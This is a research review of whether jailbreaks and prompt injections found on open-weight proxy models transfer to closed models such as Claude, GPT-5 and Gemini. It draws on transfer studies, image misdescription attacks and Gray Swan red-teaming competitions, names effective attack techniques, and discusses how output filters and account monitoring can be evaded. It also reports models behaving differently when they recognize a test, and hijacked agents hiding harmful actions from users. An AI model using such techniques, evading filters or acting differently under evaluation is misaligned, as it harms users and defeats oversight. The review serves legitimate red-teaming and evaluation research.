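Attacks can transfer much better in one direction between two models than in the other. Attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked 72 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b, while attacks from gpt-oss-20b worked 24 percent of the time on gpt-oss-120b. A similarity score like the one Angell and colleagues used is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

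Part of the reason is probably that the search stops as soon as an attack scores 5, so on an easily broken model it accepts attacks that a tougher model would have resisted. Qwen3-8B gave an answer scoring at least 4 to every request within ten attempts, and the attacks found on it almost never worked on gpt-oss-120b. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues therefore recommend larger open models as proxies. But a tougher proxy doesn't always produce attacks that transfer better. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120b, the hardest of the four to break, did worse on Llama than attacks found on either of the smaller models did.

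A tester could have used the bottom row to forecast results on the closed models. Attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked in 46 to 72 percent of tries on other open models, and the 70 percent rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash fall within that range. GPT-4o-mini was more vulnerable than forecast, and both Claude models were far less vulnerable. Success on several open models was a reasonable sign that an attack would work on some closed model, but it didn't indicate which closed models would resist.

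### Does a shared developer explain the GPT-5 result?

A high transfer rate evidently doesn't require a shared developer. Attacks transferred from gpt-oss-120b to Google's Gemini 3 Flash at exactly the same rate as to GPT-5, even though OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 and may have trained them on similar data or taught them to refuse in similar ways.

GPT-5's resemblance to gpt-oss-120b could still help attacks transfer. GPT-5 might be harder to attack than Gemini in general, and the resemblance might offset that. With 40 attacks on each model, the true success rates could also differ by around 20 percentage points in either direction.

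Among the open models, attacks on each gpt-oss model worked best when they came from the other gpt-oss model. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b worked 72 percent of the time when they came from gpt-oss-120b, and no more than 16 percent when they came from Qwen or Llama. This might be because the two gpt-oss models are similar. But they were also the hardest to break, so attacks developed on them may have been stronger.

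A second set of attacks could separate these explanations. Google also publishes open-weight models, called Gemma, so a tester could run the same search on a Gemma model and replay the results on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Suppose the Gemma attacks worked 40 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 70 percent on Gemini, while the gpt-oss attacks worked equally well on both. The Gemma attacks would then do relatively better on Google's closed model, and the gpt-oss attacks on OpenAI's, which would be good evidence of a family effect. If the Gemma attacks also worked equally well on both targets, there would be no sign of a family effect.

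Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute Claude's results to how Anthropic trains its models, not to their size, because the larger Opus did no better than the smaller Sonnet. That is plausible, but two models from one company are weak evidence. Both are also newer than GPT-5, and any filters around them may have stopped some of the attacks.

### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

Image attacks on closed models often transfer at very high rates, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks rarely transfer. The attacks have different goals. An image jailbreak has to make a model answer harmful requests, while most of the recent attacks on closed models only have to make it misdescribe a picture, for example by reporting a ship where a person sees a dog.

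To make a model describe a picture of a dog as a ship, the attacker changes the picture until open vision models compute much the same numbers for it as for a picture of a ship. Refusal training doesn't prevent this, because describing a ship is harmless. Vision models all learn to recognize the contents of ordinary photographs, so they may well rely on some of the same fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues found for image classifiers. An image jailbreak also has to affect what the language model does after the image is processed, and models are less likely to share a weakness at that stage.

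A closed model that misdescribes nine out of ten altered pictures could therefore still refuse every harmful request. Misdescription can be dangerous in other ways, such as when a model reads medical scans or road scenes, but its transfer rate shouldn't be used to estimate how often jailbreaks transfer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested a new attack of this kind and seven older ones in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026). Each attack altered 1,000 pictures to resemble 1,000 others. For the new attack, the researchers used five open models to make the changes and limited the change in each color value to 16 steps out of 255. A judge then scored from 0 to 1 how closely the target's description of the altered picture matched its description of the picture being imitated. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

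| Closed model | Attack published in 2025 | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

Claude did not have the advantage here that it had in the conversational study. GPT-5.4 was the hardest model to fool with the new attack, and Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6. The test used 1,000 pictures, so the difference between the two Claude models is unlikely to be due to chance. Ranking the providers by their resistance to one kind of attack would have given the wrong order for the other.

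The attacks ranked far more consistently. Wang and colleagues also tested six open models, and all eight attacks came out in the same order on all 12 models, open and closed. The attacks were easier to rank because some were very weak and others very strong, but even those with similar success rates stayed in the same order. Testing one open model would have identified the best attack for every closed model in the study.

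For these image attacks, results on the open models were an excellent predictor of how the attacks would rank on the closed models, but a poor predictor of how often they would succeed. The new attack worked on 86 to 90 percent of pictures on the open models, while its success rate on the closed models ranged from 61 to 93 percent.

### Studying a proxy or studying the target

A replay measures how well a proxy's attacks work on the target, but not how much better the tester could have done with direct access to it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) compared replayed attacks with direct-access ones, again using altered pictures.

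Their method first finds which parts of a picture most affect a model's description of it. The researchers covered one part at a time, asked the model about the picture and recorded how its answers changed, which took 121 questions per picture. In the direct version, they questioned the target itself. In the proxy version, they questioned Qwen3-VL, an open model, and did not query the target until the final test. Both versions then used the same eight open vision models to alter the picture, concentrating on the parts that mattered most.

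| Target | Proxy version | Plausible range | Direct version | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 86–97% | 97% | 92–99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 72–88% | 85% | 77–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 54–73% | 70% | 60–78% |

Direct questioning did slightly better on every target, but each rate comes from only 100 pairs of pictures and the ranges overlap. Across all three targets, the proxy version succeeded 238 times out of 300 and direct questioning 252 times, a difference that could still be due to chance.

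The results for Claude are the most informative, because the questioning made little difference on the other two models. Without questioning, the attack succeeded on 91 percent of pictures for GPT-5, 83 percent for Gemini, and only 19 percent for Claude. Questioning Claude directly raised its rate to 70 percent, and questioning the open proxy, Qwen3-VL, raised it to 64 percent. The proxy therefore produced 45 of the 51 percentage points gained by questioning Claude directly.

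That is the clearest evidence in these studies that an open model can substitute for a closed one for a narrow purpose. Qwen3-VL identified which parts of a picture matter, and two models that describe pictures well are likely to identify similar parts, though they may refuse different requests. The direct version also had no access to the target's internals, so we can't infer from the comparison what Anthropic's own red-teamers could do with Claude.

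The success rates depend on a lenient threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted any similarity of at least 0.3 as a success. Three people reviewed the proxy version's results without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge about 94 percent of the time, so the threshold roughly matches what people would call a success. But many of the successes were partial. The researchers chose three keywords for each imitated picture, and the descriptions included all three in only 10 to 19 percent of cases.

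At Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, the direct version's rates fell to 69 percent on GPT-5, 59 percent on Gemini and 31 percent on Claude. At 0.8, they were 28, 29 and 7 percent. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made this comparison only for the direct version, so it doesn't show whether the proxy version would do as well under a stricter standard.

Success also depends on how much the attack can change the picture. The main results allowed each color value to move by up to 16 steps, and at that limit Claude looks moderately vulnerable. With a limit of eight, the direct version succeeded on 82 percent of pictures for GPT-5, 46 percent for Gemini and no more than 5 percent for Claude, which looks almost immune at that level. With a limit of four, the rates were 26, 11 and 1 percent.

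The same attack on what seems to be the same model can produce very different success rates. Wang and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy both tested the 2025 attack in the earlier table. Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 44 percent on Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the more lenient threshold, which should have raised their rate. Wang and colleagues call their target only "Claude 4.6", so it may have been Opus rather than Sonnet. They also asked for a description in one short sentence, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set no length limit. Until someone runs the attack both ways on the same model version, neither figure is a safe estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

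## Evidence from public red-teaming competitions

Competitions can show whether attacks transfer in both directions between open and closed models, because people attack both kinds under the same rules and the organizers can then try the successful attacks on every other model. Replaying attacks from open models on closed ones shows transfer in only one direction. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, has run two large competitions of this kind, both targeting AI agents.

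### The 2025 competition

The first competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to disclose another patient's records. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Gray Swan kept the models anonymous and paid out $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

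Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the competition's results. The researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. They ran these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten.

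The researchers also tried attacks that had worked on one model on the others, and saw three patterns:

- Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too.
- Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses.
- Some models gave way to attacks from almost any source. Two of the most vulnerable were Llama 3.3 70B, which is open, and o3-mini, which is closed.

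Zou, the competition paper's lead author, said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 percent of attacks work on other models.

The first pattern may be partly due to how participants worked. Attacks that had succeeded on OpenAI's o3 were among the most transferable, but o3 was added to the competition late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models. If they reused those on o3, many of the attacks that succeeded on o3 had already worked on other models.

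Some attacks needed only small changes to work in many scenarios. One template succeeded in 58 percent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closed models, but in only 33 percent on the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's second competition tested only prompt injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents wrote code, operated a computer or used tools such as email. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

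An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply showed any sign of it. This rule widened the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5 percent, a 17-fold difference. But Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and Opus in roughly 2 percent, a difference closer to eightfold. The rest of the gap arose because Opus, when hijacked, usually showed some sign of it in its reply.

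The organizers asked providers to turn off external filters, so the results apply to the models rather than the products built on them. Participants could also see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers often can't. Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they could hardly have favored Claude.

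### Running the attacks on every model

After the competition, the organizers removed duplicates from the successful attacks and sampled up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 models in the competition, including its original target, and on two other models. Of the sampled attacks, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 276 against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. Only 44 came from successes against Opus 4.5, because so few attacks had worked on it.

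| Model the attacks came from | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% or more | Up to 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun on the source) | 44–81% |

In this sample, none of the hundreds of successful attacks developed against Qwen worked on Opus, while attacks that broke Opus worked about half the time or more on almost every other model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way pattern.

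The zero rate is fairly precise, since with 276 attacks the true rate is plausibly no higher than 1.4 percent. The rates for Opus's attacks are less precise. The 44 percent rate comes from only 44 attacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 59 percent.

Both figures come from single attempts. Even when rerun on the Claude and GPT models they were found on, attacks succeeded only 50 percent of the time or somewhat more, about the same as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Qwen. Attacks found on Opus therefore worked roughly as well on some other models as on Opus itself, so a transfer rate near 50 percent does not suggest that they depend on a quirk of Opus.

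Repeated attempts could also succeed where a single attempt failed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had had the same 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99 percent of cases. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and persistence helps less with those.

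#### The 95 attacks that stayed on Qwen

Dziemian considers the 95 published Qwen attacks safe to release because they worked on no closed model. Only the reruns could have shown this, so the 95 are presumably among the 276 Qwen attacks that were rerun. If so, the other 181, about two thirds, worked on at least one closed model.

That is very different from the zero on Opus. An open model could yield many attacks that work on closed models in general but be useless for attacking a particular one.

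Calling these attacks "safe" is also a strong claim, because each was tried only once on each closed model. An attack with a 5 percent chance of working on each of ten models would fail on all ten about 60 percent of the time.

### Do attacks on robust models exploit a more general weakness?

The competition organizers think an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits something fundamental in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often use simpler tricks that better-trained models resist. CAISI says only that the most widely transferable attacks may exploit shared weaknesses.

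Much of the asymmetry would appear even if the organizers were wrong, because Opus is much harder to break than Qwen. About 1,420 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Qwen and about 67 on Opus. Even if all 67 also worked on Qwen, they would make up only about 5 percent of Qwen's 1,420, so transfer from Qwen to Opus had to be rare whatever kinds of weakness the two models have. The remaining difference, between 5 percent and zero, is small, and participants had originally found most of the 67 attacks on Opus or Sonnet.

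The attacks that broke Opus are clearly stronger than average, however. They worked on every other model at least 44 percent of the time, while the typical attack in the set worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16 percent of the time. But a stronger attack need not exploit a different kind of weakness. Suppose ten attacks, graded from 1 to 10 by strength, are tried on two hypothetical models, Larch and Heron. Attacks graded 3 or higher break Larch, but only those graded 9 and 10 break Heron. Both attacks that break Heron also break Larch, while only two of the eight that break Larch also break Heron, even though the models have exactly the same weakness and Heron is just more resistant.

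If only strength mattered, any attack that broke a harder model should also break an easier one, apart from random failures. Many exceptions would suggest that the models have different weaknesses. The reruns can't settle this because, with one try per attack and rerun success rates not far above half, chance alone would produce many exceptions.

There is some evidence of real differences in which techniques work on which models. Attacks that insert invented reasoning for the agent to adopt worked well on the Claude, GPT and open models. Counterfeit formatting was especially effective on Claude and GPT, while the open models were more susceptible to some techniques that did not rank highly overall. If these differences hold up, a tester who used an open model to choose which techniques to try on Claude could choose the wrong ones.

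#### Easier scenarios

Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, but they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks that broke Opus therefore come from fewer scenarios, probably the easier ones, which may partly explain their success on other models.

A fairer comparison would use only attacks from those 13 scenarios. If Qwen's attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, about 97 would qualify. All of these failed on Opus, so easier scenarios can't explain the zero success rate, though with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 percent. Easier scenarios might explain a good part of the 44 to 81 percent.

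#### Unequal effort

The organizers checked whether some models looked weak only because more people had attacked them. They found no sign of this, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had probably refined an attack a good deal by the time it worked on Opus, while someone attacking an easier model could stop at a first rough version. Nobody knows how the attacks developed on Qwen would have done on Opus if participants had kept improving them after the first success.

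A tester who uses an open proxy can keep improving an attack after it first works. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the attack more likely to transfer, though they studied jailbreaks transferred between open models rather than prompt injections on closed ones.

#### Attacks that participants carried between models

Participants could try the same text on one anonymous model after another. If someone developed an attack on several easier models before it worked on Opus, the organizers could record it as an Opus attack, and its later success on the easier models would be expected. Successes on the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely, so people evidently reused what worked.

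The zero transfer rate from Qwen to Opus suggests that participants seldom reused attacks between the two models. If Qwen's sample had included copies of attacks that succeeded on Opus, those copies should have worked on Opus about half the time. But the sample left out many of Qwen's successes, and removing duplicates may have hidden other copies. Records of where each participant first tried each attack would show how often attacks were reused. Dziemian says that the UK AISI and CAISI received the full competition data, so they may be able to check.

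#### Thousands of attacks, far fewer ideas

The organizers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each. The largest contained 63 attacks, which presented the agent's task as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian calls this a structural weakness in how language models process instructions.

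This result is good evidence that the nine models share a vulnerability to that template, but it doesn't show that they fail for the same reason. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant, so the number of models a group reached also depends on how many models that person tried. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of all activity.

Automated attack programs can also produce many versions of the same few attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment with two attack programs and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and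 on 11 against the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few techniques.

The plausible ranges for Qwen and Opus above are probably too narrow because they treat every attack as independent. If the 276 attacks use only 20 techniques, the transfer rate is much less certain than it would be with 276 independent attacks.

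### Open, or just easier to attack?

The four open models in the 2026 competition were fairly easy to attack, and the results for closed models suggest that this affects transfer more than whether a model's weights are public. Qwen's results therefore don't show that attacks on open models in general fail to transfer to robust closed ones.

| Target | Weights | Share of the rerun attacks that worked |
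|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

Nova 1 Premier was about as vulnerable as Qwen, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more vulnerable than either version of Kimi K2. (The Kimi models can't process images, so the organizers tested them on 2,449 of the attacks.)

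Attacks from other closed models mostly failed on Opus too. Of the 67 or so attacks that worked on Opus, at least 22 came from Opus itself and at least 18 from Sonnet. The other 11 models, seven of them closed, supplied 2,485 attacks, and fewer than 30 of those worked. A tester who had used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a proxy for Opus would have done little better than one who used Qwen. Sonnet was the only other good source of attacks on Opus. It is both robust and from the same developer, so these results can't show which of the two mattered.

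A robust open model would be the informative test, but the competition had none. Even against SecAlign 70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, 217 attacks succeeded, nearly five times as many as against Opus. The closest evidence comes from conversational jailbreaks, a different kind of attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120b, the hardest to break of the four open models they tested, worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in 18 percent of tries. This suggests that a robust open model can be somewhat useful as a proxy even for Claude.

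Open models may have been easier to attack because their developers spent less on safeguards. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes the company's first contest, in 2024. He says open models from Chinese laboratories could often be broken within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had invested much more in safeguards, took many hours. Developers' spending on safeguards can change between releases. In CAISI's later tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, so it would be a better choice than Qwen for repeating the comparison.

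#### Capability is a poor guide to robustness

The 2026 results give little support for choosing an open model as a proxy because it is about as capable as the target. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, was −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30 percent of the time if the two were unrelated (p = 0.3).

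With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to 0.29, so a strong negative correlation is still possible. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the exam, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. On the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition, o3-mini and o4-mini differed widely in robustness despite having similar capabilities.

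Within a model family, capability may be a better predictor of robustness. Attack success rates fell from 1.3 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent on Opus 4.5. But these are only three models, and Anthropic may have trained the larger ones more thoroughly against prompt injection.

Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship between capability and attack success than Gray Swan's competitions did, but they used language models as attackers, and the gap in ability between attacker and target varied widely. In the competitions, the attackers were people and all the targets were fairly capable.

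### Later rounds

In March 2026 Dziemian said Gray Swan planned to update the benchmark every quarter through new competitions. Kahn reports that the company launched a larger prompt-injection contest on October 20, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan does not appear to have published transfer results from that contest by early December.

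Gray Swan does publish newer results for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and draws on attacks from 19 public competitions. Attack success rates for each model show which ones are hard to attack, but a tester choosing a proxy also needs to know which attacks work on both the proxy and the target.

The 2026 transfer results are already out of date for the closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests by July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document. If replayed on these models, the 2,679 attacks would probably have low success rates regardless of source, partly because developers received the successful attacks on their own models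 and on the open ones for training. A new comparison needs new attacks, with equal effort on each source and several attempts on each target.

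## The difference between a closed model and a deployed system

Gray Swan's 2026 competition tested models without their external filters. An attack on the public version of Heron, by contrast, targets a product in which the model is only one part. The provider may screen each message before it reaches the model, add instructions that users can't see, screen the answer, monitor the account for misuse, and change any of this later.

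Suppose a tester sends Heron 100 attacks that worked on Larch. An input filter stops 50. The model complies with 20 of the other 50, and an output filter stops 15 of those answers. The transfer rate to the product is 5 percent, although the model complied with 40 percent of the attacks that reached it.

### Before the answer

An input filter is usually a separate model that reads each message and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Putting a downloadable filter such as Meta's Llama Guard in front of Larch can only approximate the deployed system's filter.

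A product may also change the user's message. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, one user query often passes through several model calls, including a safety check and a step that rewrites the query. An attack that depends on exact wording, such as a nonsense string, might not work after the query is rewritten.

Heron also runs with hidden instructions from its provider. A tester writing instructions for Larch can only guess at them, and small differences may matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites research in which trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as extra spaces, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, and it concerns accuracy rather than refusals.

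In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much a product can differ from its model. They held the same 14 conversations in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers. They chose API versions that OpenAI says are for evaluating ChatGPT's behavior. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and people graded the replies for problems such as flattery and reinforcing delusions.

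In one study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. The sample was small, the graders agreed only moderately, and the study can't show whether hidden instructions, filters or something else caused the differences.

Larch stands in for Heron's model layer, but Heron may run on more than one model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI shifts particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that outsiders can't test this routing at scale. With such routing, a harmful request and a harmless one might reach different models.

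Even an open model can vary if the tester uses a hosted copy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that one hosting company disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran gpt-oss-120b, while another did not. Precision can affect a model's behavior, so a downloaded copy is a more dependable proxy.

### Output screening

An output filter checks a model's answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut the answer off. Lian and colleagues believe that a filter on Microsoft's Azure service cut off some of GPT-5's answers in their 2026 tests. If so, those attacks transferred to the model, but the service blocked them. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Azure has a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. The 19 percent success rate that Lian and colleagues measured therefore applies to GPT-5 on Azure, and the same attacks might succeed more often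 through OpenAI's API.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output filters that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. When tested on jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the system refused 14 percent of attempts without the filters and more than 95 percent with them. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

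Some safeguards block far more attacks than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks written in fluent text succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard and 3 percent with a guard model, a separate model that screens for harm. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference, and the sixth lowered the rate only to 65 percent. A tester who added one of those six to Larch might wrongly conclude that safeguards hardly affect transfer.

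Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tried ten attacks on seven models with six filters. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last three columns show the share of attempts in which the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer. (OpenAI's o3 is a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter.)

| Class of attack | Success with no filter | Missed by OpenAI's moderation tool | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by o3 |
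|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model repeatedly rewrites the request | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | 32% | 22% | 4% | 1% |

Some of the missed attempts failed on the model anyway, so these shares are not success rates against the filtered system. For the coding disguise, 54 percent of attempts succeeded on the model and 47 percent got past OpenAI's tool. The share that did both could be anywhere from 1 to 47 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives 25 percent, but that estimate holds only if the tool was equally likely to miss successful and unsuccessful attacks.

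In the same study, the o3 filter also flagged 14 percent of harmless requests on similar topics. Another filter missed almost no attacks on GPT-4 Turbo but flagged every harmless request, so no provider could use it. Most of these attacks also target models rather than filters, and an attacker who planned for a filter might do better.

But evading a filter can make the model's answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks of the type that had evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74 percent to 32 percent, and the other cut it to 49 percent. An attack that evades Heron's filters may therefore get less useful help than a simpler attack gets from an unfiltered Larch.

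Open proxies can't reproduce the newest filters in that paper because those filters partly rely on the activations of the model they protect. A tester could train a similar filter on Larch's activations, but their arrangement is different from the protected model's, so the two filters might miss different attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues believe that a system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its filters. If so, tests on an unfiltered Larch are a poor guide to Heron on any topic that Heron's filters cover. But the Anthropic filters in these papers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a topic such as phishing, the model's own refusals may still be the main defense, in which case tests on Larch would be a better guide to Heron.

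### Account monitoring

A provider can also look for misuse across many messages. A limit on attempts against Larch imitates this only crudely. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to a system with Anthropic's older filters and found 13 serious jailbreaks, about one for every 53,000 queries. A serious jailbreak had to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. With a filter that reads each answer together with its request, they found two in 226,000 queries, though with so few jailbreaks the improvement could be due to chance. The red-teamers had permission, but an ordinary user who sent thousands of questions about weapons would give the provider many chances to intervene. None of these filter studies measured how many attackers a provider would catch, so the effect on transfer is unknown.

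Providers can also shut out legitimate testers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restricted benchmarking in their terms, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

### Later updates

A provider can change a product without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for changes to the filters, infrastructure or settings around the same model, and "product drift" for replacing or removing the model. For example, DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases over 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

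A model's behavior can change drastically while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another team's August results from the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as good behavior, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Results for GPT-4o were about the same on both dates, which suggests that GPT-5 had changed rather than the test.

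Choosing a fixed version of a model only partly protects against changes in the deployed system. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one fixed version began refusing two questions about veterinary cases that it had previously answered. The provider's documentation allowed for changes to the request routing and safety filters around the model. Outsiders often cannot check for such changes. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but none let outsiders verify that the system they were using was the one described in its safety report. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

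These changes make an old finding hard to recheck. Suppose an attack developed on Larch worked on Heron in March and fails in June. The developer may have fixed the weakness, a new filter may have blocked the text, or the attack may have failed by chance. Larch hasn't changed, so it can serve as a control. If the attack still works on Larch as often as before when scored by the same judge, the test itself probably hasn't changed.

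The tester should also repeat the attack on Heron several times to measure ordinary variation, because changes larger than that are less likely to be noise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

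*AI Assurance* says that providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months, so eventually nobody can repeat the test. Another host sometimes keeps offering a retired model. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, for example, but Amazon's service listed it until September. A different host may use different filters, though, so a result there might not match the original product.

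### When a model recognizes a test

Some models behave differently when they recognize that someone is testing them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from closed models. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognized it was being tested in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of those from a destructive coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert misbehavior increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested.

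A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use can reverse a safety conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests, below a safety limit of 10 percent. If misbehavior is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

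A proxy may not recognize the same tests as the target. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. The four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The closed models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest in each family did best. A tester might therefore use a test that Larch mistakes for real use but a newer Heron recognizes as a test.

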